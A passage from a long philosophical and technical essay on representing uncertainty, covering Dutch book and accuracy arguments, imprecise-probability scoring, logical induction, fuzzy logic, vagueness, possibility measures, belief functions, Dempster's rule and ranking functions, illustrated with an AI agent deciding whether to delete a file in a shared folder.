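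A defender of probability has good replies to both points. Every valid proof, including those in geometry textbooks, has premises at least as strong as its conclusion, but it can still persuade people who find the premises more obvious. On the point about frequencies, Norton uses "fair" to mean that both sides do equally well over time, whereas Ramsey and de Finetti need only prices that the agent regards as fair. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 has such prices, and the theorem is needed to show that they can't both be fair.

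Neither reply justifies the single price, and Norton's criticism is more effective here. Norton considers an agent whose evidence is completely neutral among three outcomes, so that the evidence supports every outcome and every outcome's negation equally. If this agent accepted an even bet of $1 on each outcome, it would win one bet and lose two, for a net loss of $1 whatever happened. Norton concludes that the agent's mistake would be accepting the bets, not judging the evidence neutral. An agent with a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1 would refuse these bets.

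Norton does not think that everyone should use two prices either, which would replace a "dogma of precision" with a "dogma of imprecision". In Norton's view, the right rules depend on the circumstances. Insurers and traders have to name prices for uncertain events, and they would be foolish to let others build a Dutch book against them. The agent in the shared folder takes a kind of gamble whether it moves the file or leaves it, but no opponent can choose which side it takes or at what price, and it can also ask the user.

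### Penalties for inaccuracy

De Finetti came to prefer another argument, partly because bettors have reasons to misstate their prices. It replaces the bookmaker with a penalty for inaccuracy, usually the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score counts truth as 1 and falsity as 0, and adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A receive a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not A is true. Credences of 0.5 in each receive 0.50. An agent with the first pair of credences can therefore know that the second pair is more accurate without learning anything about A.

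One set of credences dominates another if its penalty is lower in every possible case. De Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, a set of credences is dominated exactly when it allows a Dutch book. Seidenfeld and colleagues show why by plotting the credences in A and not-A as a point in a square. The corner (1, 0) represents A being true, the corner (0, 1) represents A being false, and the additive credences lie on the diagonal between them. If an agent's credences are (0.6, 0.7), the nearest point on the diagonal is (0.45, 0.55). Moving there brings the agent closer to both corners and lowers its penalty by 0.045 whether or not A is true.

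In 1982 Lindley extended the result to a wide class of penalties, but only up to a change of scale, much as Cox's theorem does. The philosopher James Joyce turned it into an argument about rational belief in 1998, on the grounds that beliefs aim at the truth whether or not anyone bets on them. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, then removed the change of scale. Their theorem covers any finite list of events and has two parts:

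- If an agent's credences come from some probability distribution, no other credences do at least as well in every case.
- If they don't, some credences that do come from a probability distribution have a strictly lower penalty in every case.

The theorem assumes that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each credence, and that each of these penalties varies continuously and is proper. A proper penalty is one that an agent expects to minimize by stating its real credence. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in E expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 on that event, and announcing 0.65 would raise the expected penalty to 0.2425. The proof generalizes the picture above. Any proper penalty behaves like a squared distance, so moving non-additive credences to the nearest additive ones reduces the penalty whatever is true.

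The charge of avoidable inaccuracy depends heavily on the penalty being proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between credence and truth, rather than its square. Predd and colleagues point out that this penalty is not proper, since an agent with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if it is honest and 0.47 if it announces 0.65. Under this penalty, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A receive a total penalty of exactly 1 whether or not A is true. No other pair of credences can do better in both cases, because the penalties for the two cases always add up to 2, so the inaccuracy is no longer avoidable.

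Joyce (2009) defends propriety by arguing that any probability distribution could be the right response to some evidence. For instance, an agent might know that the chance of A is exactly 0.6, and a measure of accuracy should not then encourage it to believe something else. This demand is reasonable, but it protects only agents whose beliefs are already probabilities.

The other assumptions are less of a worry. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the conclusion holds under much weaker conditions than requiring the total penalty to be a sum of separate penalties. The restriction to finitely many events is harder to remove. In *Accuracy and Infinity*, Kelley and Neth describe an agent with credences about how much energy a particle collision will release, which could be any whole number from 0 up. For each number N, the agent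 gives probability 1/√(N+1) to an amount of at least N. These credences obey the axioms and might match the best physical theory, yet their total Brier penalty is infinite whatever amount is released. Someone certain of a single amount, even the wrong one, would have a finite penalty. So with infinitely many events, requiring credences to be undominated can rule out good probabilities. Some other penalties avoid this result, but unlike the Brier penalty, they don't weight every credence equally.

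### Is a lower probability a forecast?

We can apply the accuracy argument to the shared-folder example. If we score the lower probabilities of the six events in the first section's table as if they were ordinary credences, the total penalty is 3.64 if (a) is true and 2.04 if (b) or (c) is. The single distribution that splits the 0.8 evenly dominates them because its penalty is lower in every case, at 1.92 and 1.12 respectively.

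But a lower probability of 0 for (b) reflects a lack of support, not a judgement that (b) is probably false. It is a mistake to score the 0 as an estimate of whether (b) is true, just as it is a mistake in the Dutch book argument to treat a buying price as a fair price. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* makes the related point that work on scoring starts from the assumptions that any two credences are comparable and that a number from 0 to 1 captures the comparison.

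Like Cox's theorem, the accuracy theorem leaves open how to divide the 0.8, because no probability distribution dominates any other.

### No ordinary score for a range

A fairer test would score both bounds. Seidenfeld and colleagues try a version of the Brier score that uses whichever bound is closer to the truth. The penalty is the squared distance from the upper bound to 1 if the event happens, and the square of the lower bound if it doesn't. An agent that reports "between 0.3 and 0.7" gets a penalty of 0.09 either way. One that always reports "between 0 and 1" gets a perfect 0, so this score favors reports that give no information.

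No adjustment of the formula solves the problem. A score is strictly proper if an honest report is always the uniquely best one. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no score that is a single real number is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a similar result for credal sets. They call a score proper if every distribution in the agent's set gives an honest report at least as high an expected score as any other report. The only scores that meet this condition give every report the same reward.

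A short argument shows why. Compare the report "between 0 and 1" with the report "exactly 0.6".

1. An agent in complete ignorance has every distribution in its set, including certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't. For its honest report to do at least as well according to all of them, "between 0 and 1" must score at least as well as "exactly 0.6" whatever happens.
2. An agent whose credence is exactly 0.6 must expect at least as good a score from saying so as from saying "between 0 and 1".
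3. A report that never scores better can match the other on average only if the two always score the same.

The same is true of any other number strictly between 0 and 1, and similar reasoning applies to narrower ranges. So no score can both treat complete ignorance fairly and reward knowledge.

Philosophers have drawn conclusions favouring precise credences from such results. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2017 that, on plausible assumptions about how to measure accuracy, someone who cares only about accuracy can't be required to have imprecise credences, and that even permitting them is hard to justify. Joyce had argued both that accuracy is the standard for credences and that sets of probabilities are the right model of belief. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general form of the 2011 theorem to argue that these views are incompatible.

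These results show that a single number can't measure both how close a report is to the truth and how well its width fits the evidence. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reward agents for honest ranges, but it doesn't show that an agent whose only evidence is the undated note would be more accurate with a precise credence in (b). According to Singh and colleagues, the philosopher Jason Konek regards the lack of an exact counterpart to ordinary scoring as a feature of imprecision itself.

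### Other kinds of score

One reply is to use a score made of several numbers instead of one. Seidenfeld and colleagues construct such a score, in which the numbers are compared in order and later ones only break ties. It is strictly proper for an agent that follows the maxmin rule, which ranks options by their worst expected value over the credal set. But it can't serve directly as a payment, or as the single reward signal usually used to train a machine.

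Schervish and colleagues (2025) keep an ordinary proper score but ask which single forecasts the agent would consider acceptable under it. If a forecast counts as acceptable whenever it is best according to some member of the agent's set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. This method works even if the set has gaps. But someone who sees the agent choose only one forecast learns only one member of the set.

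The agent's decision rule also affects what the agent reveals about its uncertainty. Under the maxmin rule and the Brier score, an agent whose probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.7 announces 0.5, and one whose probabilities range from 0.6 to 0.9 announces 0.6. Both figures look precise, but neither shows how wide the range was.

In a scheme proposed by Singh and colleagues, the person who uses the forecast gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.5 and 0.7. The user will act on a weighted average of the two ends of the reported range and give the forecaster a share of the benefit. The user tells the forecaster in advance how likely each set of weights is, but draws the weights at random only after receiving the report. A false range would produce the wrong average for nearly every draw, so the forecaster does best by reporting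 honestly, provided that the user's best action is sensitive enough to the probabilities.

This scheme gets around the impossibility result, but it requires the forecaster to judge each report by the user's random weights, and every set of weights turns the range into a single distribution. In effect, the scheme rewards an honest range through a lottery over precise forecasts. The randomness is essential, because Singh and colleagues prove that payments of this kind can't be strictly proper under any fixed weighting rule that respects preferences that hold under every distribution in the set. Applying the scheme to machine learning remains future work.

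A good score may not even guarantee calibration. According to Singh and colleagues, Fröhlich and Williamson found in 2024 that scoring well and being well calibrated go together for precise forecasts, but not always for imprecise ones.

### Reasoners with limited time

Both arguments support the full set of probability axioms, which require credence 1 in every logical truth as well as additivity. No general procedure can identify every logical truth. Suppose an agent is about to run a clean-up script on the shared folder and has read both the script and the list of files. Together these may settle whether the script will delete the report. If they do, a fully coherent agent would immediately have credence 0 or 1, however long the code takes to trace. A real agent might sensibly have credence 0.5 until it has traced the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about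 people who don't know that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved. Their doubts expose them to a sure loss but may be more reasonable than a confident guess.

The Dutch book argument therefore needs a weaker standard for reasoners with limited time. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical claims. Each day the reasoner posts a price for each claim, and traders buy and sell at those prices while a theorem prover slowly adds to the list of proven claims. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit, and the paper gives an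 algorithm for one.

Several guarantees follow from this one condition:

- The price of each claim settles down over time, and the final prices form a probability distribution.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 as the series goes on, even if the proofs would take far longer to find.
- If a fast program can list a series of cases in each of which exactly one of three claims is provable, the three prices come ever closer to adding up to 1, even while the reasoner can't tell which claim it is.
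- If no fast program can predict certain remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1.

A reasoner can thus approach additivity as it works, without having to satisfy it from the start. On any particular day its prices may still break the axioms, and the paper gives no useful limit on how long the errors last. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

If a claim can be neither proved nor disproved from the theorem prover's axioms, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. The condition doesn't determine where, so two logical inductors can settle on different prices for the same claim. Logical induction also assumes that traders buy and sell at the same price, so it gives no new reason to accept a single price.

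## Are fuzzy degrees a kind of uncertainty?

The arguments so far concern propositions that are either true or false. Vague statements, such as "the report is old" in the shared-folder example, don't fit that description. Fuzzy logic gives them degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Credences use the same scale, so people have often taken fuzzy logic for a rival to probability.

The electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced the underlying theory in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives each thing a membership degree from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description. For "numbers much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested degrees of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500, and called such a choice "precise, albeit subjective". If a thing fits A to degree x and B to degree y, then:

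- it fits "not A" to degree 1 − x;
- it fits "A and B" to the smaller of x and y;
- it fits "A or B" to the larger of x and y.

A report that is old to degree 0.6 and long to degree 0.3 is therefore "old and long" to degree 0.3 and "old or long" to degree 0.6. Zadeh compared "and" to two sieves placed one after the other, which let through only what fits the finer mesh, and "or" to two sieves side by side, which let through whatever fits the coarser one.

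These rules are truth-functional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* explains, this means that the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts, so swapping one part for another with the same value doesn't change the value of the whole. Other truth-functional rules are common. Zadeh's paper includes the product, and the last row of this table comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz.

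| Degree of "A and B" | Degree of "A or B" | "A and B" when both parts have degree 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| smaller of x and y | larger of x and y | 0.5 |
| xy | x + y − xy | 0.25 |
| x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | x + y, or 1 if that is above 1 | 0 |

Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, list the choice among such systems as an unresolved problem.

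### Full bottles and risky bottles

A bottle that is 0.9 full of water is different from a bottle that has a 0.9 chance of holding water. The first contains water, while the second might contain bleach. Looking inside would change the second figure to 0 or 1 but leave the first at 0.9, because the first already describes what is in the bottle. Zadeh's 1965 paper called fuzzy sets "completely nonstatistical in nature" because their imprecision comes from a missing criterion of membership and need not involve randomness.

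### Why belief can't follow the fuzzy rules

*The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994), a published debate, includes an example from Christopher de Silva and Yianni Attikiouzel. John Doe's plane has crashed somewhere remote, and we know nothing about survivors. We might give "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5, so "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5. The rule for "and" then gives "John Doe is both dead and alive" a degree of 0.5, though this is impossible and should get 0.

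Suppose A is either true or false, and an agent believes it to degree x. Zadeh's rules give "A and not-A" the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. An agent whose beliefs followed these rules would therefore give some belief to contradictions unless it was certain about everything.

A different rule for "and" wouldn't help. Van Horn's point about conjunctions showed that no such rule can give the correct degree for both "A and A" and "A and not-A" when A has degree 0.5. In the table, the minimum gives the correct degree for the first (0.5), Łukasiewicz's rule for the second (0), and the product for neither. According to *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, any fully truth-functional representation of belief can express very little, and at worst only plain true and false.

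The same mistake can occur with only three values. Dubois and colleagues note that many people have read the third truth value in Stephen Kleene's logic as "unknown". On that reading, the truth table makes "A or not-A" unknown whenever A is unknown, even though an agent needs no evidence to know that "A or not-A" is true. The alternatives to "unknown" are "known to be true" and "known to be false", and all three describe an agent's knowledge, not the proposition.

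### Elkan's theorem

In 1993 the computer scientist Charles Elkan used a similar argument against fuzzy logic itself. He added a fourth rule to Zadeh's three, that logically equivalent statements have the same degree. In classical logic, "if A then B" can be written as "not both A and not-B" or as "B, or neither A nor B". If A has degree 0 and B has degree 0.5, then under Zadeh's rules the first version has degree 1 and the second has degree 0.5. Elkan proved that if the two versions must always have the same degree, the degrees of any two statements are either equal or add up to 1. So if one statement is completely true, every other statement must be completely true or completely false.

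In the 1994 debate, Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets rejected the fourth rule. The two versions of "if A then B" match only if "B or not-B" is completely true, and for gradual properties it isn't. Someone 1.75 metres tall might be tall to degree 0.5, and then "tall or not tall" also has degree 0.5. In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), Dubois and Prade argued more generally that degrees of truth can be truth-functional because they apply to gradual statements, whereas degrees of uncertainty about true-or-false statements can't be.

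This answers the theorem, which shows that graded truth-functional logic can't keep all the laws of classical logic, because defenders of graded logic never required it to. Elkan's practical warning still holds, though. A programmer tidying up a set of fuzzy rules may well replace one version of "if A then B" with the other out of habit and change the results without noticing.

Elkan also doubted that fuzzy rules could handle evidence. In Elkan's example, the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. If a watermelon is by definition red inside and green outside, the fuzzy minimum rule gives "watermelon" 0.5. Elkan wanted a higher figure, since the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets correctly replied that probability wouldn't allow a higher figure either, because a conjunction is never more probable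 than its less probable part. But Elkan was right that belief in a conjunction depends on how its parts are related. If the parts have probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of both can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so no fixed formula can calculate it from those two numbers alone.

Engineers had built fuzzy logic into camcorders, car transmissions and other devices, and it worked. Researchers disagree about why. By Elkan's account, a typical fuzzy controller had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. Each rule linked sensor readings directly to settings, and engineers tuned the numbers until the device ran well, so he argued that other formalisms with tunable rules should have done equally well. Hamid Berenji, a NASA researcher, replied that fuzzy sets keep the number of rules small because each rule covers a range of readings. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither makes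 the devices' success evidence about how to represent belief.

### Rudeness and serious harm

The best case for membership degrees in AI agents comes from vague instructions, such as "don't be rude" or "avoid serious harm". The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith's account of vagueness fits them well. On this account, as described in the review *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), "bald" is vague because whenever two people have very similar hair, the claim that one is bald is very close in truth to the claim that the other is. Similarly, if two drafts of an email differ by one comma, it would be odd for one to comply fully with "don't be rude" and the other to violate it. An assistant that sorts drafts into "rude" and "not rude" has to draw a line somewhere, and then has no reason to improve a draft that barely passes, or to prefer a brusque draft to a vicious one when both fail. Degrees of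 rudeness give it a reason to do both.

Degrees also let an agent move smoothly between rules. Suppose it must act at once if the possible harm is slight, and wait 60 minutes for objections if the harm is serious. An action whose harm is slight to degree 0.75 and serious to degree 0.25 could get a weighted average of the two waits, 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 60 = 15 minutes. Dubois, Prade and Smets say such averaging is common in fuzzy control and stress that it has nothing to do with uncertainty. An agent that confused degrees with probabilities would treat an action with a 25% chance of wiping a hospital's records as mildly harmful and wait only 15 minutes, when it should wait longer.

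But a user who says "serious" doesn't supply the 0.25, just as the undated note didn't supply a probability for (b). A designer might also avoid membership degrees by estimating the damage directly and including its severity in the value of each outcome. That may partly explain why so few AI papers use many-valued logic to represent gradual properties, another question that Dubois and colleagues leave open.

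### Two probabilistic accounts of vagueness

One alternative is to keep every statement true or false and treat the word's boundary as unknown. On this view, "old" begins at some definite age, and a degree of 0.6 for eight months means a 60% chance that the boundary is at eight months or below. The idea is nearly as old as fuzzy sets. Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, credits Loginov with suggesting in 1966 that a membership degree is a conditional probability. In Elkan's 1994 version, the degree to which 1.80 metres is tall is the probability that someone of that height would be labelled tall, given no other information. *Membership functions and probability measures of fuzzy sets* (Singpurwalla and Booker, 2004) also disputes that uncertainty in natural language calls for something other than probability.

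The labelling version is practical because a developer can measure how often people call a message rude. But a message that 60% of readers find outrageous and 40% find harmless is different from one that everybody finds somewhat rude. The idea of an unknown boundary has a further problem, because there may be no fact about the user or the English language that sets such a boundary.

Dorothy Edgington accepts that truth comes in degrees but argues that the degrees obey rules like those of probability. The degree of "A and B" is the degree of A times the degree B would have if we counted A as true. Suppose one reply is completely polite but only half brief, and another is half polite and half brief. The minimum rule gives both 0.5 for "polite and brief", though the first is plainly better. If politeness and brevity don't affect each other, Edgington's rule gives the first 0.5 and the second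 0.25. It also gives "A and not-A" a degree of 0, because counting A as true makes not-A false. But her rule is not truth-functional, because the degree of B given A depends on what the two statements mean, not only on their degrees.

### Combining the two kinds of degree

An agent often faces vagueness and ignorance together. Suppose a user asks it to archive old reports, and it isn't sure of a particular report's date.

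| Age of the report | Probability | Membership in "old" | Probability × membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 8 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 14 months | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

In 1968 Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event as its expected membership, the probability-weighted average of its membership degrees. Here that is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.43. *On the Expected Value of Fuzzy Events* generalizes the definition to averages that, like capacities, need only respect the order of events, so the method doesn't depend on additive beliefs.

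Smith turns the same calculation into a theory of belief. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016) quotes the theory as "degree of belief is expected truth-value". On this theory, the agent believes to degree 0.43 that the report is old and 0.57 that it isn't. With Zadeh's rules for truth, it also believes to degree 0.17 that the report is both old and not old, and 0.83 that it is one or the other.

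These figures violate additivity only slightly. The smaller and larger of two numbers always add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, so the degrees of "A and B" and "A or B" add up to the degrees of A and B, as they do in ordinary probability. The only classical rules that fail are that "A and not-A" has degree 0 and "A or not-A" has degree 1, and they fail only for vague statements. Such beliefs also don't lead to sure losses, provided that a ticket on a statement pays the statement's degree of truth in dollars. Tickets on "old" and "not old" then always pay $1 between them, which is what the agent would pay for the pair.

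If a statement must be completely true or completely false, its expected truth value is its probability. Smith's theory therefore still requires dividing the 0.8 in the earlier example, where exactly one of (a), (b) and (c) is true.

The unknown-boundary view also gives 0.43 for "old", if the agent's opinion about the boundary is independent of its opinion about the report's age. It gives 0 for "old and not old", so the two theories agree about the simple statement but disagree about the compound ones. Under either theory, the user can't tell from the number alone whether checking the report's date would help, because an agent that already knew the report's exact age and judged it old to degree 0.43 would give the same number.

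### Ngo's objection to true-or-false propositions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned more broadly whether ideal reasoning should assign credences to true-or-false propositions at all. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Does this include a future in which people have become a different species through genetic engineering, or have uploaded their minds to computers? Ngo argues that if the friend never considered these possibilities, there may be no fact about whether the claim covers them.

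Ngo's second objection is that we reason mostly with models, and a model can be close to the truth without being exactly true. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it doesn't follow that every point on the Earth's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre, because the Earth has mountains. Ngo would therefore judge the model as a whole. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be exactly right, but it is much closer to the truth than Newton's physics, which is much closer than Aristotle's. Credences in the exact truth of these theories would all be near 0 and wouldn't reflect these differences. Ngo admits, however, that there is no generally accepted definition of closeness to the truth, and doesn't recommend adopting fuzzy logic wholesale.

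One critic replied that fuzzy truth values discard the information that matters. If a friend says a shop is "500 metres away", it is useful to know how many metres the estimate might be off by, which is a distance rather than a degree of truth. The critic added that a Bayesian can treat what the friend meant as a hidden variable, which may stay uncertain even after the agent has learned every physical fact. The critic compared this to temperature in a simple statistical model of a gas, where knowing every particle's velocity still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. Ngo agreed that fuzzy values don't help much with single propositions, and based the argument for them on models instead.

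Another participant gave a different argument for graded truth, based on paradoxes. "This sentence is false" can't be either true or false, but it can consistently be half true. Adding a third value isn't enough, since "this sentence is either false or half true" causes the same trouble. A continuous scale from 0 to 1 avoids such paradoxes, provided that "not completely true" can't be expressed in the language, because its truth value would jump at the top of the scale. This reason for accepting degrees of truth doesn't depend on ignorance of the world.

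The hidden-variable reply seems to me to keep the mathematics of probability while giving up much of its justification.

If no fact settles what the friend meant, a bet on the claim never pays out, and there is no truth value to score the credence against. So the Dutch book and accuracy arguments don't apply to the claim, but that doesn't support non-additive degrees either. This matters less in practice for the agent in the shared folder, because it can ask whether eight months counts as old. The user's answer will set a boundary even if there was none before.

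## What can possibility measures, belief functions and sets of probabilities express?

Fuzzy degrees don't help with the 0.8 in the shared folder, but possibility measures, belief functions and credal sets can all represent it without dividing it between (b) and (c). All three give the same numbers in this example, though they differ in what else they can express and in how they update on new evidence.

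### Possibility and necessity

A possibility measure starts with a degree π from 0 to 1 for each outcome, and at least one outcome must get 1. An event is as possible as its most possible outcome. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation:

Π(A) = the largest π(ω) among the outcomes ω in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not-A)

Nothing in the folder counts against (b) or (c), so both have possibility 1. Deletion is possible only if the note has lapsed, so (a) has possibility 0.2. The necessity of "(b) or (c)" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The necessity of (b) alone is 0, because its negation includes (c), which has possibility 1.

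The idea behind possibility measures predates their name. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory* (Spohn, 2017), the economist George Shackle proposed degrees of "potential surprise" in 1949, which equal 1 minus the degrees of possibility.

An agent can express complete ignorance by giving every outcome possibility 1. In *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, Martin, Singer and Williams (2025) describe this as something possibility theory can do and probability theory can't. A single probability distribution, even a uniform one, can't represent all the distributions that ignorance leaves open.

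With a possibility measure, though, an agent can register some support for a claim or some support against it, but not both at once. Some outcome always has possibility 1, so either A or not-A has possibility 1, and therefore A and not-A can't both have necessity above 0.

### Belief functions

Belief functions remove this limit. The agent distributes a total weight of 1, its mass, over sets of outcomes. The mass m(X) is the part of its belief that supports X without supporting anything more specific. The belief in A adds up the mass that guarantees A, and the plausibility of A adds up the mass that is compatible with A:

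bel(A) = the sum of m(X) over all non-empty sets X contained in A

pl(A) = the sum of m(X) over all sets X that overlap A = 1 − bel(not-A)

The statistician Arthur Dempster arrived at these formulas in 1967 by carrying probabilities over from one question to another. In the folder example, the agent has probabilities for whether the note still applies, and carrying them over to the question of what the user authorised gives m({b, c}) = 0.8 and m({a, b, c}) = 0.2. Both (a) and (b) have belief 0, but (a) has plausibility 0.2 and (b) has plausibility 1.

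Denœux (2020) describes the general construction as a mapping from an ordinary probability space to sets of answers, which makes a belief function mathematically equivalent to a random set. The initial probabilities are additive, and additivity fails only for the second question, what the user authorised, because knowing the note's status wouldn't settle it. Glenn Shafer developed belief functions into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book, and looked back on its origins in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016).

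The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1 − bel(A) − bel(not-A) as a measure of how silent the evidence is about A. In the folder, this is 0.2 for (a) and 1 for (b). For a probability function it is always 0, and the philosopher Franz Huber reads this as a claim that evidence is never silent about anything.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

Suppose the agent also finds a message in which the user says "the old report" can be deleted. The agent judges to degree 0.5 that the message is about this file. From this message alone, it assigns mass 0.5 to {a} and the remaining 0.5 to {a, b, c}.

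Dempster's rule combines the two pieces of evidence, on the assumption that they are independent. It multiplies each mass from the note by each mass from the message, and assigns the product to the outcomes that both allow:

| | Message is about this file (0.5) | Message is about another file (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Note applies (0.8) | no outcome: 0.4 | {b, c}: 0.4 |
| Note has lapsed (0.2) | {a}: 0.1 | {a, b, c}: 0.1 |

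The note and the message can't both hold, so the agent discards the 0.4 in the first cell and divides the other masses by the 0.6 that remains. In symbols, with K for the discarded conflict,

m₁₂(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K).

The resulting masses are 2/3 on {b, c}, 1/6 on {a} and 1/6 on {a, b, c}. Deletion now has belief 1/6 and plausibility 1/3, and its negation has belief 2/3. No possibility measure could represent this state, because both deletion and its negation have positive belief.

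Reading the same numbers as bounds on an unknown probability gives a very different result. The note would then mean that deletion has a probability of at most 0.2, and the message that it has a probability of at least 0.5. No distribution satisfies both bounds. If the agent instead keeps every distribution that satisfies either bound, along with all their averages, it ends up with every possible distribution, which represents complete ignorance.

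The contradiction comes from treating each piece of evidence as a judgment on the whole question. Someone who prefers credal sets could model the reliability of the note and the message together, rule out the case in which both are reliable, and also get a range from 1/6 to 1/3. Dempster's rule does that calculation directly, but it is appropriate only if the two reliabilities are independent.

### The ladder of generality

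For the note alone, the credal set contains every distribution P with P(a) ≤ 0.2. P̲(A) and P̄(A) denote the lower and upper probabilities of A.

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* explains that an event's lowest and highest probabilities always occur at the set's corners, so an agent doesn't need to search the whole set for them. This set has four corners: certainty of (b), certainty of (c), and the two distributions that put 0.2 on (a) and 0.8 on either (b) or (c). For every event, the lower probability equals the belief and the necessity, and the upper probability equals the plausibility and the possibility.

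The three theories agree here because the note is an especially simple kind of evidence. In general, as Spohn sets out, possibility measures are a special case of belief functions, which are a special case of sets of probabilities.

A possibility measure is the plausibility function of a belief function whose masses lie on nested sets, each inside the next. The note's two sets, {b, c} and {a, b, c}, are nested. The message adds {a}, and neither {a} nor {b, c} contains the other, so the combined evidence needs a more general belief function.

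Every belief function is in turn the lower probability of a credal set, the set of all distributions that give each event a probability at least as high as its belief. But some credal sets have lower probabilities that aren't belief functions. Suppose the agent knows only that none of (a), (b) and (c) has a probability above one half. Each pair then has a lower probability of 0.5, and each single outcome has 0. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, but the masses of a belief function must sum to 1.

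Credal sets can also express comparisons that lower and upper probabilities can't. Suppose the agent knows only that (b) is at least as likely as (c). The probability of (c) then can't exceed one half. The set of all distributions that meet this limit has the same lower and upper probabilities as the agent's set, but it includes distributions that make (c) more likely than (b).

Ordinary probability functions are belief functions with all their mass on single outcomes. They aren't possibility measures, except when one outcome is certain.

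Belief functions are more general than possibility measures, but they can require far more numbers. With 20 outcomes, an agent needs 20 degrees to specify a possibility measure, while a belief function can have masses on more than a million sets. So an engineer may have good reason to use a possibility measure even when it represents the evidence imperfectly.

### Ranks and outright belief

The theories above all deal in degrees, but people also simply believe things. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn designed ranking functions to represent both. A rank κ measures disbelief, from 0 for what the agent doesn't disbelieve to infinity for what it considers impossible. It follows two rules:

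κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B)

κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

The agent believes a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0. In the folder example, the agent might give (a) rank 2 and both (b) and (c) rank 0. It would believe that the user didn't authorise deletion, and suspend judgement between (b) and (c). If it then learns that (c) is false, (a) keeps rank 2 and the agent believes (b).

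The first rule makes ranks look like possibility degrees on a reversed scale, but Spohn argues that they differ in how they handle conditioning. Possibility theory has more than one candidate rule for conditioning. Suppose (b), (c) and (a) have possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the agent learns that (b) is false. It could divide the other two degrees by 0.5, which raises (c) to 1 and (a) to 0.4. Or it could raise only (c) to 1 and leave (a) at 0.2. Spohn thinks the meaning of "possible to degree 0.5" gives little reason to choose one rule over the other.

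Ranking functions also differ from belief functions when uncertain evidence arrives. Combining the note with the message turned nested masses into masses that weren't nested, whereas updating a ranking function by Spohn's rules yields another ranking function.

The main attraction of ranks is that if an agent believes A and believes B, it also believes "A and B". This can fail if belief just means high probability. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, but one is certain to win.

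But the agent in the folder now believes (b) because of a note that had a 20% chance of having lapsed, and it can't work out from a rank of 2 how often such a belief will be wrong. That is a serious gap for an agent deciding whether to touch someone's files. Spohn admits he doesn't know how ranks relate to probabilities, and recommends developing the two theories side by side.

### Smets and the empty post

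In the first section, learning that (c) was false left deletion anywhere from 0 to 1 if the agent updated each distribution separately, but at no more than 0.2 under Dempster's rule. For any event B that the agent learns, the two methods give these lower bounds for A:

- Updating each distribution: P̲(A and B) / [P̲(A and B) + P̄(B and not-A)].
- Dempster's rule: 1 − pl(B and not-A) / pl(B).

For (b), the first is 0 / (0 + 0.2) = 0 and the second is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8.

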